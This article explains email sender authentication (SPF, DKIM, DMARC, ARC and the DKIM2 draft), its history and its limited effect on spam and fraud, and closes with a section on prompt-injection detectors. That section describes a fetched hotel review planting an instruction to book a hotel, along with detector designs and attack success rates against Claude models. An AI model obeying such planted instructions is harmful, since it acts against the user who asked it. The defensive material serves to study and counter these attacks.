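The first part gives the version of SPF. The second permits the server at 192.0.2.10 to send mail, and "-all" means mail from any other server fails the check. Cautious domain owners write "~all" instead, which marks mail from other servers as doubtful.

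The receiving server takes the domain from the envelope sender, looks up the domain's SPF record, and checks whether the record lists the connecting server. It can do this before any of the message's text arrives.

SPF does not check the From line, so a forger can use their own domain on the envelope and put the bank's address in the From line, which the customer sees. SPF can also fail when someone forwards mail. Suppose a customer gives the bank an alumni address, and the university forwards its mail to the customer's Gmail account. Gmail receives the bank's message from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list, so the check fails unless the university replaces the envelope sender with its own address.

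### DKIM

DKIM attaches a digital signature to the message, so the route it takes matters less. The check has four steps:

1. The bank's server calculates a hash of the message's text and of selected header lines, which must include the From line. It signs the result with a private key.
2. It adds a header line containing the signature, the signing domain and the name of the key.
3. The receiving server looks up the matching public key in the signing domain's DNS records.
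4. It uses that key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the signed parts.

A domain publishes its public DKIM key in its own DNS records, so DKIM doesn't need the certificate authority that software publishers need to link their keys to their names.

A DKIM signature survives forwarding if the forwarder leaves the message unchanged, but one added line of text breaks it. Like SPF, DKIM does not require the domain it checks to match the From line, so a message can carry a valid signature from an attacker's domain. The receiver also can't infer much from a missing signature, because DKIM provides no way to learn whether the bank signs all its mail.

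### DMARC

DMARC closes the gap between these checks and the From line. The current version of the standard is Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. A message passes if at least one of these statements is true:

- SPF passes, and the domain of the envelope sender matches the domain in the From line.
- DKIM passes, and the signing domain matches the domain in the From line.

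The match can be strict, which requires identical domains, or relaxed, which also accepts two domains that belong to the same organisation, such as news.bank.example and bank.example. Nearly all owners find the relaxed version sufficient, but it lets anyone who controls the DNS records of a single subdomain send mail as the whole bank. Herr and Levine therefore advise owners to be careful about whom they give subdomains to.

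The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail:

`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example`

The "p" stands for policy and has three values. With "none", the owner expresses no preference. With "quarantine", the owner considers failing messages suspicious, and receivers usually put them in the spam folder. With "reject", the owner considers a failure a clear sign that someone is misusing the domain. The last part of the record is an address for reports, which many receivers send daily. The reports list the servers that have been sending mail in the domain's name and whether that mail passed the checks.

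These reports matter because few large organisations know every system that sends their mail. A bank may have forgotten a payroll service or an old server in a branch office. Domain owners usually start with a policy of "none", use the reports to find and fix their own unauthenticated mail, and only then choose a stricter policy. This process can take many months. The "none" policy works like an application allowlist in audit mode, except that the reports come from other people's servers.

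A pass shows only that the owner of the domain authorised its use. Under the standard, receivers decide whether the message is safe or wanted, and they may still block a message that passes.

### Three messages

Suppose that bank.example has a correct SPF record, signs all its mail with DKIM and has a DMARC policy of "reject".

The first message is a forgery. The attacker owns attacker.example and has set up SPF and DKIM for it properly. The message has an attacker.example address on the envelope and alerts@bank.example in the From line. SPF passes because the attacker's server is on the attacker's list, and DKIM passes because the signature matches the attacker's key. But both checks passed for attacker.example, which doesn't match bank.example, so DMARC fails, and the bank's policy is to reject the message.

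For the second message, the attacker registers bannk.example, publishes correct records for it, and writes to the same customers from alerts@bannk.example. All three checks correctly pass, because the attacker owns that domain. DMARC protects only the exact domain, and the standard explicitly excludes look-alikes. It also excludes the display name, which is free text beside the address, so an attacker can write "Bank Customer Service" there with any address. Many phones show only the display name until the reader taps it.

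The third message is genuine. Ana, who works at the bank, writes to a mailing list for accountants at list.example. The list adds "[accounts]" to the subject line and an unsubscribe footer to the body, then sends the message to every member with its own address as the envelope sender. SPF passes for list.example, but that domain doesn't match the From line. The bank's DKIM signature fails because the list changed the text, so DMARC fails too. If the list had forwarded the message unaltered, the bank's signature would have remained valid and DMARC would have passed.

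| | Forgery | Look-alike | Mailing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain in the From line | bank.example | bannk.example | bank.example |
| SPF | Passes for attacker.example | Passes for bannk.example | Passes for list.example |
| DKIM | Passes for attacker.example | Passes for bannk.example | Fails for bank.example |
| DMARC | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Is the message honest? | No | No | Yes |

The look-alike is a false negative and Ana's message is a false positive. The false positive is hard to fix because the list's copy of Ana's message closely resembles the forgery. Many lists add their own DKIM signature, and then both messages pass checks for some other domain but not for bank.example. Ana's message also has a broken signature from the bank, but a forger could easily add a fake one that fails the same check.

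### Sender ID and ADSP

Since the early 2000s, engineers have argued about which address to check and what to do when the check fails. In 2004 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, set up a group to combine SPF with a Microsoft proposal called Caller ID. The result, Sender ID, could check an address from the message's headers, usually the From line, which is closer to what the recipient sees.

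The group collapsed within the year. Microsoft had applied for patents on part of the method, and open-source projects such as Apache and Debian would not accept its licence terms. Another objection was that Sender ID could reuse SPF records that domain owners had written for checking the envelope sender. A mailing list's server might pass SPF for the list's own domain but fail Sender ID, because the From address belonged to a member whose domain had never listed that server. The IETF published both methods as experiments in 2006, and by 2012 it had found that Sender ID was little used. SPF became a proposed standard in 2014.

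DKIM, which combined proposals from Yahoo and Cisco, became a standard in 2007. The IETF added Author Domain Signing Practices (ADSP) in 2009 to deal with missing signatures. ADSP let a domain's owner declare that the domain signed all its mail, or also that any unsigned message was "discardable". Hardly anyone adopted it. ADSP relied on DKIM alone, so a message could fail because of a single broken signature, and it had no reporting system to alert owners to their own mistakes. The IETF withdrew it in 2013.

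By then a group of large mail providers and often impersonated companies, including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, PayPal and Bank of America, had published a first draft of DMARC. It added a second way to pass and a system of reports, both of which ADSP lacked.

### Yahoo, AOL and the mailing lists

A strict DMARC policy suits a domain that sends only receipts and account notices, since nobody posts those to a mailing list. In April 2014 Yahoo published a "reject" policy for yahoo.com, the domain its ordinary users wrote from. Spammers had been forging Yahoo users' addresses in messages to those users' contacts, and the policy let other providers reject the forgeries. AOL had a similar problem and did the same later that month.

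Mailing lists around the world began to malfunction. Suppose a Yahoo user posted to a list with 1,000 members, 400 of them at providers that honoured DMARC policies. Those providers would refuse the 400 copies sent to their users. List software generally treats repeated refusals as a sign that an address no longer works, so after a few such posts it could unsubscribe all 400 members, while the Yahoo user stayed on the list. Engineers had already seen this happen with ADSP.

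Critics accused Yahoo and AOL of leaving others to deal with the consequences of the two companies' security failures. The criticism has some merit, since mailing list operators had to make the repairs and had no say in the policy. But Yahoo's users were suffering abuse, and no gentler DMARC setting would have stopped the forgeries without disrupting the lists.

List operators adapted by changing the From line. Some lists replace the author's address with their own, so a message from Ana appears to come from the list. Others encode the author's address, turning bob@example.com into an address like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The message then passes DMARC because the list authenticates it under its own domain. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established. They also partly defeat DMARC's purpose, because the From line no longer shows the author's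 real address and members get used to seeing a familiar name beside an unfamiliar domain.

### ARC

The IETF tried to fix DMARC failures on forwarded mail with Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which it published as an experiment in 2019. When Ana's message reaches the list, the list's server checks it and records that it passes DMARC. The server then makes its changes and signs both the record and the altered message. A member's mail provider finds that the altered message fails DMARC, but it can accept the message based on the list's signed record that it passed on arrival. If the message goes through several forwarders, each adds its own record to the chain.

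ARC does not stop a forwarder from lying. An attacker can write a message in the bank's name, add a statement that it passed DMARC on arrival, and sign the statement with a valid key. The signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true. ARC also records that a forwarder handled the message, but not what the forwarder changed.

A valid signature did not show that a forwarder was trustworthy, so receivers had to decide which forwarders to believe. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, report that nobody managed to build a reputation system for forwarders that worked across the internet. Even the early adopters fell back on allowlists of forwarders whose statements they accepted. This worked between organisations that knew each other, but there are too many forwarders, and they change too often, for anyone to list them all. Nachenberg raised the same objection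 to software allowlists.

In January 2026 Seth Blank, a co-chair of the IETF's DMARC working group, reported seeing evidence that ARC had been strongly adopted. Within days Blank was more comfortable with retiring ARC even before a successor was ready, according to a message quoted in *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment* (Brotman, 2026). But according to the group's new charter, on the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)* page, ARC achieved "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact".

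The two sides may have been counting different things. A large provider that adds ARC statements to everything it forwards counts as an adopter, but few receivers let those statements change a decision. The group's charter gave it one task, to declare ARC "historic", and set a target of November 2026 for requesting approval. Subject lines in the IETF's mail archive show that members were still debating the idea in late July.

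### The DMARC revision of 2026

DMARC was widely used for more than a decade before it entered the IETF's standards track. The 2015 version was an informational document from outside the IETF's process. The IETF published the revision in May 2026 as a proposed standard, the first level of that track.

Much of the revision concerns the damage that began in 2014. Under the revision, domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a "reject" policy. An owner who still wants to should first use "none" for at least a month, then "quarantine" for an equally long period, and compare the results. The working group cared about the exact wording because "MUST NOT" is a prohibition in IETF documents, while "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions for good reasons. *DMARCbis WGLC Significant(ish) Issue* (2024), a message to the group, pointed out that the draft used "MUST NOT" in one place and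 "SHOULD NOT" in another. The final text uses "SHOULD NOT" in both.

The rule for receivers is stricter. They must not reject a message solely because it fails DMARC and the domain's policy is "reject". They must also consider other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending patterns or the result of a content filter. If they have none, they must treat the policy as "quarantine".

Herr and Levine write that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail, that few organisations consider how their policies affect it, and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that". Providers have a reason to ignore the rule, because following it lets more forgeries into spam folders, where some people will find and believe them.

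The working group also debated dropping SPF from DMARC. Many domain owners have published SPF records that permit very large ranges of servers, often because they send mail through a service that thousands of other companies use. If that service does not check which domains its customers may use, one customer can send mail in another's name and pass both SPF and DMARC. The group could not agree to remove SPF, but the standard describes how owners can stop SPF passes from a risky service counting toward DMARC, and it forbids domains with a "reject" policy from relying on SPF alone.

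Receivers have also changed how they decide whether two domains belong to the same organisation. They used to consult a shared list of endings, such as .com and .co.uk, under which anyone can register a name. Now they look for DMARC records at each level of the domain name, using at most eight lookups. Receivers that still use the old method may occasionally reach a different answer.

### The DKIM redesign

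Work on a replacement for DKIM is well advanced. The ninth revision of the IETF working group's draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), appeared on 1 November. Employees of Yahoo, Google and the email company Fastmail wrote it.

In DKIM2, a forwarder that changes a message must attach instructions for undoing the change, which the draft calls a recipe. When Ana's message goes through the accountants' list, the list adds a recipe for removing the "[accounts]" label and the footer, and signs the new version. The member's provider follows the recipe to recover the message as Ana wrote it, then checks the bank's original signature against it. The provider can therefore confirm for itself that the message was genuine, rather than relying on the list's assurance as it did with ARC. The list can also leave Ana's address in the From line.

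Some changes cannot be undone. For example, a security gateway that deletes an infected attachment cannot include it in a recipe. The forwarder can declare that a change is irreversible, but the message then no longer counts as fully verified, and the receiver must decide whether to accept it.

DKIM2 also addresses replay, an attack that exploits DKIM's tolerance of forwarding. A spammer opens an account with a reputable provider and sends one advertisement to an address the spammer controls. The provider signs the message, and the spammer then sends it to a million people from other servers. Every copy has the provider's valid signature, which matches the From line, so every copy also passes DMARC. DKIM cannot detect this because its signature does not cover the address on the envelope. In DKIM2, each signature includes the envelope's sender and recipients, so a copy that arrives at a different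 address does not match. A forwarder that sends copies to several people must add its own signature and mark the message as sent to multiple recipients, which can help receivers spot bulk replay.

The draft builds DMARC's central rule into the signature. A message is fully verified only if the signing domain matches the domain in the From line. If a forwarder has rewritten that line, the forwarder must have signed for the new address.

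A recipe does not show that a change was harmless. A dishonest forwarder could presumably take a genuine email from the bank, replace the whole text with a request for passwords, and attach a correct recipe for restoring the original. The receiver would have to notice how much had changed, which is a kind of content scanning, or know something about the forwarder. Clayton and colleagues expect receivers to attach a reputation to systems that alter messages. Nobody managed to build this for ARC, but it may be easier with recipes because receivers can see exactly what each forwarder did.

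### Mandates and adoption

A bank that publishes a DMARC policy gains little until receivers check it, and receivers gain little from checking until many senders publish policies, so adoption was slow while it was voluntary. In March 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of 569 businesses. Most used SPF, but only about a third had any DMARC record and fewer than 10% had a "reject" policy.

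In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to publish SPF and DMARC records within 90 days and to adopt a DMARC policy of "reject" within a year. The order applied to domains whose employees write ordinary email, and the 2026 standard advises against "reject" for such domains. The department evidently considered some disruption to mailing lists acceptable in order to stop people from impersonating the government.

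The largest mail providers later made these checks a requirement for bulk senders. Google and Yahoo began requiring SPF, DKIM and DMARC in February 2024, with Google applying the rule to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft followed in May 2025 with a similar threshold for its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. It had first planned to send mail that broke the rules to the junk folder, but decided to reject it instead. The requirements reached many senders quickly because a company that wants to email its customers can hardly do without Gmail and Outlook.

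These providers required a DMARC record, but a policy of "none" is enough. A company can therefore satisfy Google by authenticating its own mail, without asking receivers to block forgeries. The providers also did not require senders to adopt a stricter policy once their own mail passed authentication.

The most recent count of strict policies comes from DMARCguard, a vendor of email authentication tools. Of the roughly 5.5 million domains it scanned through 2026, about 702,000, or 12.8%, had a policy of "quarantine" or "reject". The figure combines the two and can't be compared directly with the 2017 study, which looked at businesses rather than domains in general.

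A count of domains also gives an abandoned blog the same weight as a national bank. A few large senders produce much of the world's mail, so strict policies could cover a much larger share of messages than of domains. Strict policies may also be more common among the brands that criminals most want to imitate, since those brands have the most to gain from them. The owners of the other seven-eighths of the domains in the scan have not asked receivers to put forgeries in the spam folder, though a receiver may still detect a forgery and do so.

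## What sender authentication did to spam and fraud

In January 2004, before the IETF had published any of these standards, Microsoft's chairman Bill Gates told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved," according to CBS News' *Gates*. He based this on what he called "proof", his term for identifying the sender. A sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a person could solve, or a computer might have to do a calculation that took little computing for a few messages but a prohibitive amount for millions. Gates thought the most promising method was a third one, in which strangers would put a small sum at risk with each email and the recipient would collect it if the message was unwanted.

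Microsoft soon made a milder prediction. In Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, a company spokesman expected spam to fall to "a very manageable level" within a couple of years. At the time, spam made up about 60% of all email.

Some of the engineers working on authentication were just as hopeful. MAAWG's *Sender Authentication*, a white paper that SPF's creator Meng Weng Wong wrote for an industry group in late 2004, said content filtering was "reaching the end of the road". Senders would authenticate themselves, receivers would check their reputations, and mail that passed both tests would skip the content filter. Mailboxes would eventually refuse all other mail, a default-deny policy for email. The timetable for the end of 2005 closed with a joke that spam would end and Bill Gates would get the credit.

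In November 2006, the software developer Wladimir Palant wrote in *What happened to the promised spam solution* that spam had become much worse. Spammers were sending it through botnets, networks of hijacked computers, and he thought this made identity checks almost irrelevant. Microsoft later put spam at 97% of all email, according to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*.

These percentages count the spam that is sent, most of which filters now hide from recipients. Gates was wrong about the amount of spam but closer to right about how much users of a large email provider would see. His payment scheme never came into wide use, so the failure of his forecast is not a fair test of authentication alone.

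### Spammers with SPF records

Spammers began publishing SPF records almost at once. CipherTrust, an email security company, checked about two million messages that its customers received between May and July 2004. Roberts (2004) reported that only about 5% came from domains with a sender authentication record, and that slightly more than half of those messages were spam. The company's press release, *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004), adds that a spam message was three times as likely to pass SPF as to fail it. *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts* (Callaghan, 2004) reports that MX Logic, a competitor, found that 10% of spam came from domains with SPF records.

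MX Logic looked again in June 2005, examining 17.7 million messages. About 9% came from domains with an SPF record, and the company classed 84% of those as coming from spammers' domains, according to MSPAlliance's *MX Logic Reports Spammers Continue To Leverage SPF And Sender ID* (2005).

Both companies sold spam filters, so they stood to gain from the finding that authentication was not enough. The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2004) called the CipherTrust survey "very weak", partly because CipherTrust claimed to have counted Sender ID records before the standard was finished. When he checked the spam he had received himself, he found some SPF records published by spammers, but very few.

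Mason (2005), a developer of the free filter SpamAssassin, published more useful numbers in *So here it is one year later*, using recent mail that five people had sorted by hand.

| | Messages | Passed SPF | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 54,725 | 2,039 | 3.7% |
| Wanted mail | 6,680 | 1,263 | 18.9% |

Wanted messages were five times as likely as spam to pass. Yet 62% of the messages that passed were spam, because these people received eight times as much spam as wanted mail. A pass therefore lowered the chance that a message was spam from 89% to 62%, which helps a filter that weighs many clues but is not enough on its own to justify delivering the message.

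CipherTrust's figures seem to conflict with this. According to a reader's comment on The Internet Patrol, a website about spam, 3.8% of spam and 2.8% of legitimate mail in that survey had passed. The two results for spam are almost identical, so the conflict is over legitimate mail. More honest senders had adopted SPF by January 2005, and the people who sort mail for SpamAssassin probably have unusually technical correspondents. Mason expected such results to vary over time and between collections of mail.

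Supporters of SPF replied that they had never designed it to stop spam. An eWeek columnist went further, arguing that spammers who authenticated were "playing right into our hands". Once a spammer authenticates a domain, receivers can recognize and blocklist it, which they can't do if he forges a different address on every message. But this works only if somebody records how each domain behaves, and if new domains are expensive or receivers distrust them.

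### The effect on forged mail

These checks are much better at the narrower job of stopping people from forging an exact domain. In an early example, Google announced in July 2008 that Gmail would reject any message from a paypal.com or ebay.com address if it failed verification, so customers would not see the forgeries even in their spam folders (Google, 2008). This was possible because PayPal and eBay had worked with Google to sign their mail consistently.

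DMARC later let any domain owner ask for the same treatment without a private agreement. HMRC, the British tax authority that criminals often impersonate to offer fake refunds, said in 2016 that DMARC had helped it cut phishing emails by 300 million that year. That figure does not show how many of the criminals switched to another address.

After Google's requirements for bulk senders took effect in February 2024, unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. An earlier rule, which required all mail to Gmail to have some form of authentication, had already reduced unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

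But an unauthenticated message is not necessarily a forgery. The number of unauthenticated messages falls when a florist sets up SPF and DKIM for a newsletter, or when a spammer sets them up for a domain bought last week, even if nobody has stopped a forgery. Google reported that 50% more bulk senders had started following good security practices, so honest senders probably account for much of the decline. For comparison, Gmail blocks 265 billion spam, phishing and malware messages in less than three weeks.

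Getting honest senders to authenticate their mail still helps Gmail catch forgeries, because less legitimate mail now looks like them. Suppose that of every 100 unauthenticated messages, 60 come from honest but careless senders and 40 are forgeries. If the honest senders start authenticating 50 of their 60, forgeries make up 40 of the remaining 50 unauthenticated messages, or 80% instead of 40%. Gmail can then treat unauthenticated mail much more strictly while blocking less legitimate mail by mistake.

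### Receivers that let forgeries in

A strict policy protects a domain only if receivers act on it. To test whether they do, Hu and Wang (2018), in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, sent forged messages to accounts at 35 popular email providers, varying the content and the impersonated domain, and recorded which messages reached the inbox. They also scanned the domains of the million most popular websites and found that 44.9% had an SPF record but only 5.1% had a DMARC record, so for most domains receivers had no instructions for handling forgeries.

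At 34 of the 35 providers, at least some forged messages reached the inbox under some conditions. More troubling, according to Wang's summary in *Re-examining Email Spoofing in the Context of Spear Phishing*, 13% of the forgeries reached the inbox even when the impersonated domain and the receiver both had strict settings.

Few of the providers warned users about a suspicious sender, and warnings were even rarer on phones. The researchers also tested a warning by sending real users a harmless phishing message. The warning made people less likely to click, but some who saw it clicked anyway.

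Providers have become stricter since then. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail began stepping up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks its rules. But these rules mainly concern bulk senders, rather than criminals who forge a single email to one accountant. Receivers that follow DMARC's 2026 revision will also still let some forgeries into spam folders.

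Researchers have also found new ways around the checks. In *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*, Shen, Wang and colleagues reported several weaknesses to email providers, and 11 providers, including Gmail and Yahoo, responded positively. *Email Spoofing with SMTP Smuggling* examines a flaw, made public in 2023, that arises when two mail servers use different rules for where a message ends. An attacker sends a single message through a reputable provider, and the receiving server processes it as two. The second can carry a forged address and still pass SPF, because it arrived from a server on the forged domain's list. The 13% figure was measured in 2018, so today's figure could be lower or higher.

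### A verified name for reputation

Authentication probably did more against ordinary spam by improving filters than by blocking forgeries. Filters had long tracked senders' behaviour, but mostly by the sending server's IP address. A company that moved to a new server lost its good record, and thousands of unrelated customers of one hosting company might share a bad one. A spammer with a botnet could send each batch of mail from a different address.

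Domain names last longer, but before authentication anyone could send mail under someone else's domain. If Gmail had scored ebay.com on every message that claimed to come from it, forgers would have ruined eBay's score or benefited from it.

Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, describes how Gmail attached reputation to verified domains instead. A summary by a reader of the paper, Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, gives the steps:

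1. Gmail used SPF or DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM, to establish which domain had sent a message. If the domain had no SPF record, Gmail guessed which servers it was likely to use.
2. It looked up the domain's reputation, a score from 0 for a domain that sent only spam to 100 for one that sent none.
3. It put mail from domains with very low scores, such as those below 5, in the spam folder. Mail from domains with high scores, such as those above 80, went to the inbox.
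4. It sent everything in between to a statistical filter.

Gmail based the score on its earlier decisions about the domain's mail and on users' corrections. Suppose a shop sends 10,000 messages, and Gmail delivers 9,900 and marks 100 as spam. Users then report 80 of the delivered messages as spam and mark 20 in the spam folder as not spam. In a simple version of the calculation, that leaves 9,840 good messages and a score of 98.4. eBay's mail signed with DomainKeys scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to allowlist it, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* by Gmail's creator, Buchheit (2007). Buchheit argued that honest bulk senders could earn reliable delivery without paying the fees that some internet providers wanted to charge.

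Gmail could authenticate the sender of about 74% of wanted mail but only about 40% of spam. Metro noticed that the paper did not explain what happened to the unauthenticated mail, which included most of the spam.

Taylor was confident that domains with scores near zero deserved them, because users who disagreed would have moved the mail out of their spam folders. That may be too optimistic, since Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen later acknowledged in *The War Against Spam* that many users hardly ever look there. If Gmail wrongly marks a small company's mail as spam and nobody notices, each mistake lowers the company's score and makes the next more likely.

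The same paper describes reputation as one of several layers, alongside hand-written and machine-learned rules. Wong had expected reputation to replace content filtering, but Gmail's reputation score for each domain depended partly on the content filters' decisions. Allowlisting declined instead. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, now says it knows of no internet provider that offers senders a place on an allowlist. A good reputation still helps a message reach the inbox, but a sender can lose it quickly.

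### A new domain, an established one and a hijacked one

A filter can combine a domain's reputation with the text of a message. For example, suppose an email asks the recipient to pay an invoice into a new bank account, and such wording is four times as common in harmful mail as in wanted mail. The filter starts with the share of the domain's earlier mail that was harmful, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by four. It marks the message as spam if the resulting probability is above 70%.

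| Sender of the invoice | Harmful share of earlier mail | Chance that the invoice is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| New domain | 50% (the filter's assumption for newcomers) | 80% |
| Established supplier | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| The same supplier, just after an attacker hijacks an account | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| The same supplier, after half its recent mail proves harmful | 50% | 80% |

The numbers are invented, and real filters use far more evidence, but the results are typical. The new domain's invoice goes to the spam folder. That is the right decision if a criminal registered the domain yesterday, but a false positive if the sender is a plumber who has just started a business. The plumber's other mail can still get through. If a message contains wording that is ten times as common in wanted mail as in harmful mail, its chance of being harmful is about 9%, and the filter delivers it. After enough such messages,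 the domain has a good record of its own.

An attacker who hijacks an established supplier's email account can send a false invoice from it. That invoice comes from the same domain as the real ones, passes the same checks and may contain the same words, so the filter cannot tell them apart on this evidence. If the attacker uses the account to send 50,000 advertisements, the sudden increase in mail and the complaints will soon expose the hijacking, but a single false invoice may cause neither. Once the domain's reputation score falls, mail from the supplier's honest employees is penalized too, because it shares that score.

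A filter can look for other signs, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a bank account the supplier has never used. The supplier's email provider can detect the unusual login and the customer's accounting system can detect the new bank account, but the customer's email provider may be unable to detect either.

### Attackers who pass the checks

Wong had foreseen much of this in 2004. In a section of the white paper, Wong played devil's advocate and advised spammers to publish SPF records, stop forging other people's domains and buy their own. Wong noted reports that spammers were already registering more than a thousand domains a week. When receivers learned to distrust new domains, spammers could wait a while before using theirs, or buy an expired domain that still had a good reputation. Wong expected reputation services to respond by erasing a domain's record when it changed hands.

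The most useful domain to buy for fraud is one that resembles a name the victim trusts. A look-alike such as bannk.example passes DMARC but starts without a reputation, so a filter may treat its mail as suspicious. But a criminal who needs to fool only one accountant can send very little mail and attract few complaints.

Spammers can also benefit from a large email provider's good reputation by opening accounts there. Taylor and colleagues found them moving to free email services because mail from these services was authenticated and came from a reputable domain. The spammers' programs created thousands of accounts, while people solved the CAPTCHAs meant to keep programs out. Some of these people were paid, and others thought they were gaining access to a different website. Receivers cannot block the whole domain of a service with millions of honest users. Google therefore had to look for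 spam in its own users' outgoing mail, often without being able to learn how the recipient's provider had classified a message.

A hijacked account is more useful to an attacker than a new one. Wong predicted that infected computers would start finding their owners' mail passwords, sending spam through the owners' providers and addressing it only to people the owners knew. An attacker with a supplier's password can also read old messages, learn when a payment is due and reply within an existing conversation with a message that passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

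Attackers can use a genuine message from a company they have not broken into. In April 2025 people received a security alert from Google's no-reply address that led to a fraudulent support page. The attackers had misused a Google feature for connecting outside applications to an account, which made Google send them an alert containing text they had supplied. They then forwarded the alert to their victims. Google's signature remained valid after the forwarding, as The Verge Today's *Google no reply dkim phishing scam* explains. Attackers had used the same method with PayPal messages the month before.

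Nick Johnson, a software developer who received the phishing message, stressed that it was "a valid, signed email" from Google, according to Vumetric's *Phishers Exploit Google Sites and DKIM Replay to Send Signed Emails* (2025). The fraudulent page was on sites.google.com, where anyone can publish a website, so even a reader who checked the link would have seen Google's name. Google was a confused deputy because it had signed text written by an outsider.

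The security training organisation SANS described this kind of replay as a known issue, but Google first told Johnson that the feature was working as intended. It then changed its mind and began working on a fix. The proposed DKIM2 standard would make such replays easier to detect, but it would not stop a company from signing text that an attacker had inserted into a genuine notice.

### Losses from business email compromise

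Much of the most expensive email fraud is business email compromise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Phishing and spoofing, a separate category, had almost eight times as many complaints but losses of only $216 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. A provider could therefore block nearly all fraudulent messages and still fail to prevent most of the losses, if the few it missed were the ones that asked companies for large payments.

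In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to have a DMARC record. The FBI reported losses of about $2.8 billion from business email compromise that year, and losses rose by about 10% in 2025. These figures cannot show that DMARC failed.

The FBI's definition of business email compromise covers hijacked email accounts, phone numbers and virtual meetings as well as impersonation. DMARC can't stop a fraudster who poses as the finance director on a video call, and a message from a hijacked account passes its checks. Losses could therefore rise even if DMARC stopped every forgery of an exact domain, for example if criminals who could no longer forge addresses turned to hijacking accounts and obtained larger payments.

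The totals include only the cases that victims submit to the FBI, and an unknown number of victims never report the crime, as CyberScoop points out. A few very large thefts, or a campaign that encourages companies to report, could change the total by hundreds of millions of dollars. The figures also can't show how much criminals would have stolen without DMARC.

A fair test would require the FBI to record how each fraud reached its victim, whether through a forged address, a look-alike domain, a hijacked account or a phone call. For forged addresses, researchers would also need to know what DMARC policy the impersonated domain had at the time and whether the victim's email provider enforced it.

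## Detectors for instructions hidden in what AI agents read

An email that passes every sender check can still contain text that hijacks an AI agent, so many developers scan what their agents read. A prompt-injection detector is a program that checks incoming text, or the agent's behavior after reading it, and blocks anything that looks like an attack.

### How detectors work

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to compare hotels, and one of the reviews it fetches contains an instruction to book a particular hotel. A text classifier would score each review by how closely it resembles known attacks, and remove any review above a set threshold before the assistant read it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three such classifiers: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard. All three are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text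 and known attacks, much as Graham trained a spam filter on sorted mail. Google offers a similar product, Model Armor, but keeps its design private. Another tool, DataFilter, uses a language model to remove the suspected instruction and pass on the rest of the text.

Other detectors test how the text affects a model. DataSentinel gives a test model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the review. If the model fails, it has evidently followed instructions in the review instead. MELON runs the assistant twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the material it fetched. If the assistant tries to book the hotel both times, the instruction to book probably came from the review rather than the user, and MELON flags it as an attack.

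Another defense is to train the assistant's own model to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text. The review then reaches the model, which should treat it as information about a hotel, not an order. A detector is a separate program that a developer can add to almost any agent. Training changes the model itself, so the company that makes the model usually does it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

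In the post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that neither method is likely to solve the problem completely. Many security specialists compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly 30 years old. A vulnerable website takes whatever a visitor types in a form and inserts it into a database command. An attacker can type text that the database interprets as part of the command, and use it to read or change the whole database.

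Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database engine never executes that text. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Detectors and training are both attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data.

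David C therefore sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had started relying on databases without protecting them, and David C worries that companies are now adding language models to their products in the same way. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

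The argument explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions. It doesn't show how often a well-trained model will obey them, and that rate has fallen substantially.

### Results from training the model

Anthropic publishes detailed figures for its Claude models. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The measured rates were lower, probably because some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

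Later models did better. In a more recent Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5, The Decoder reports. Anthropic also tested agents that operate a web browser. Without added safeguards, 31.5% of individual attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat. No attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios.

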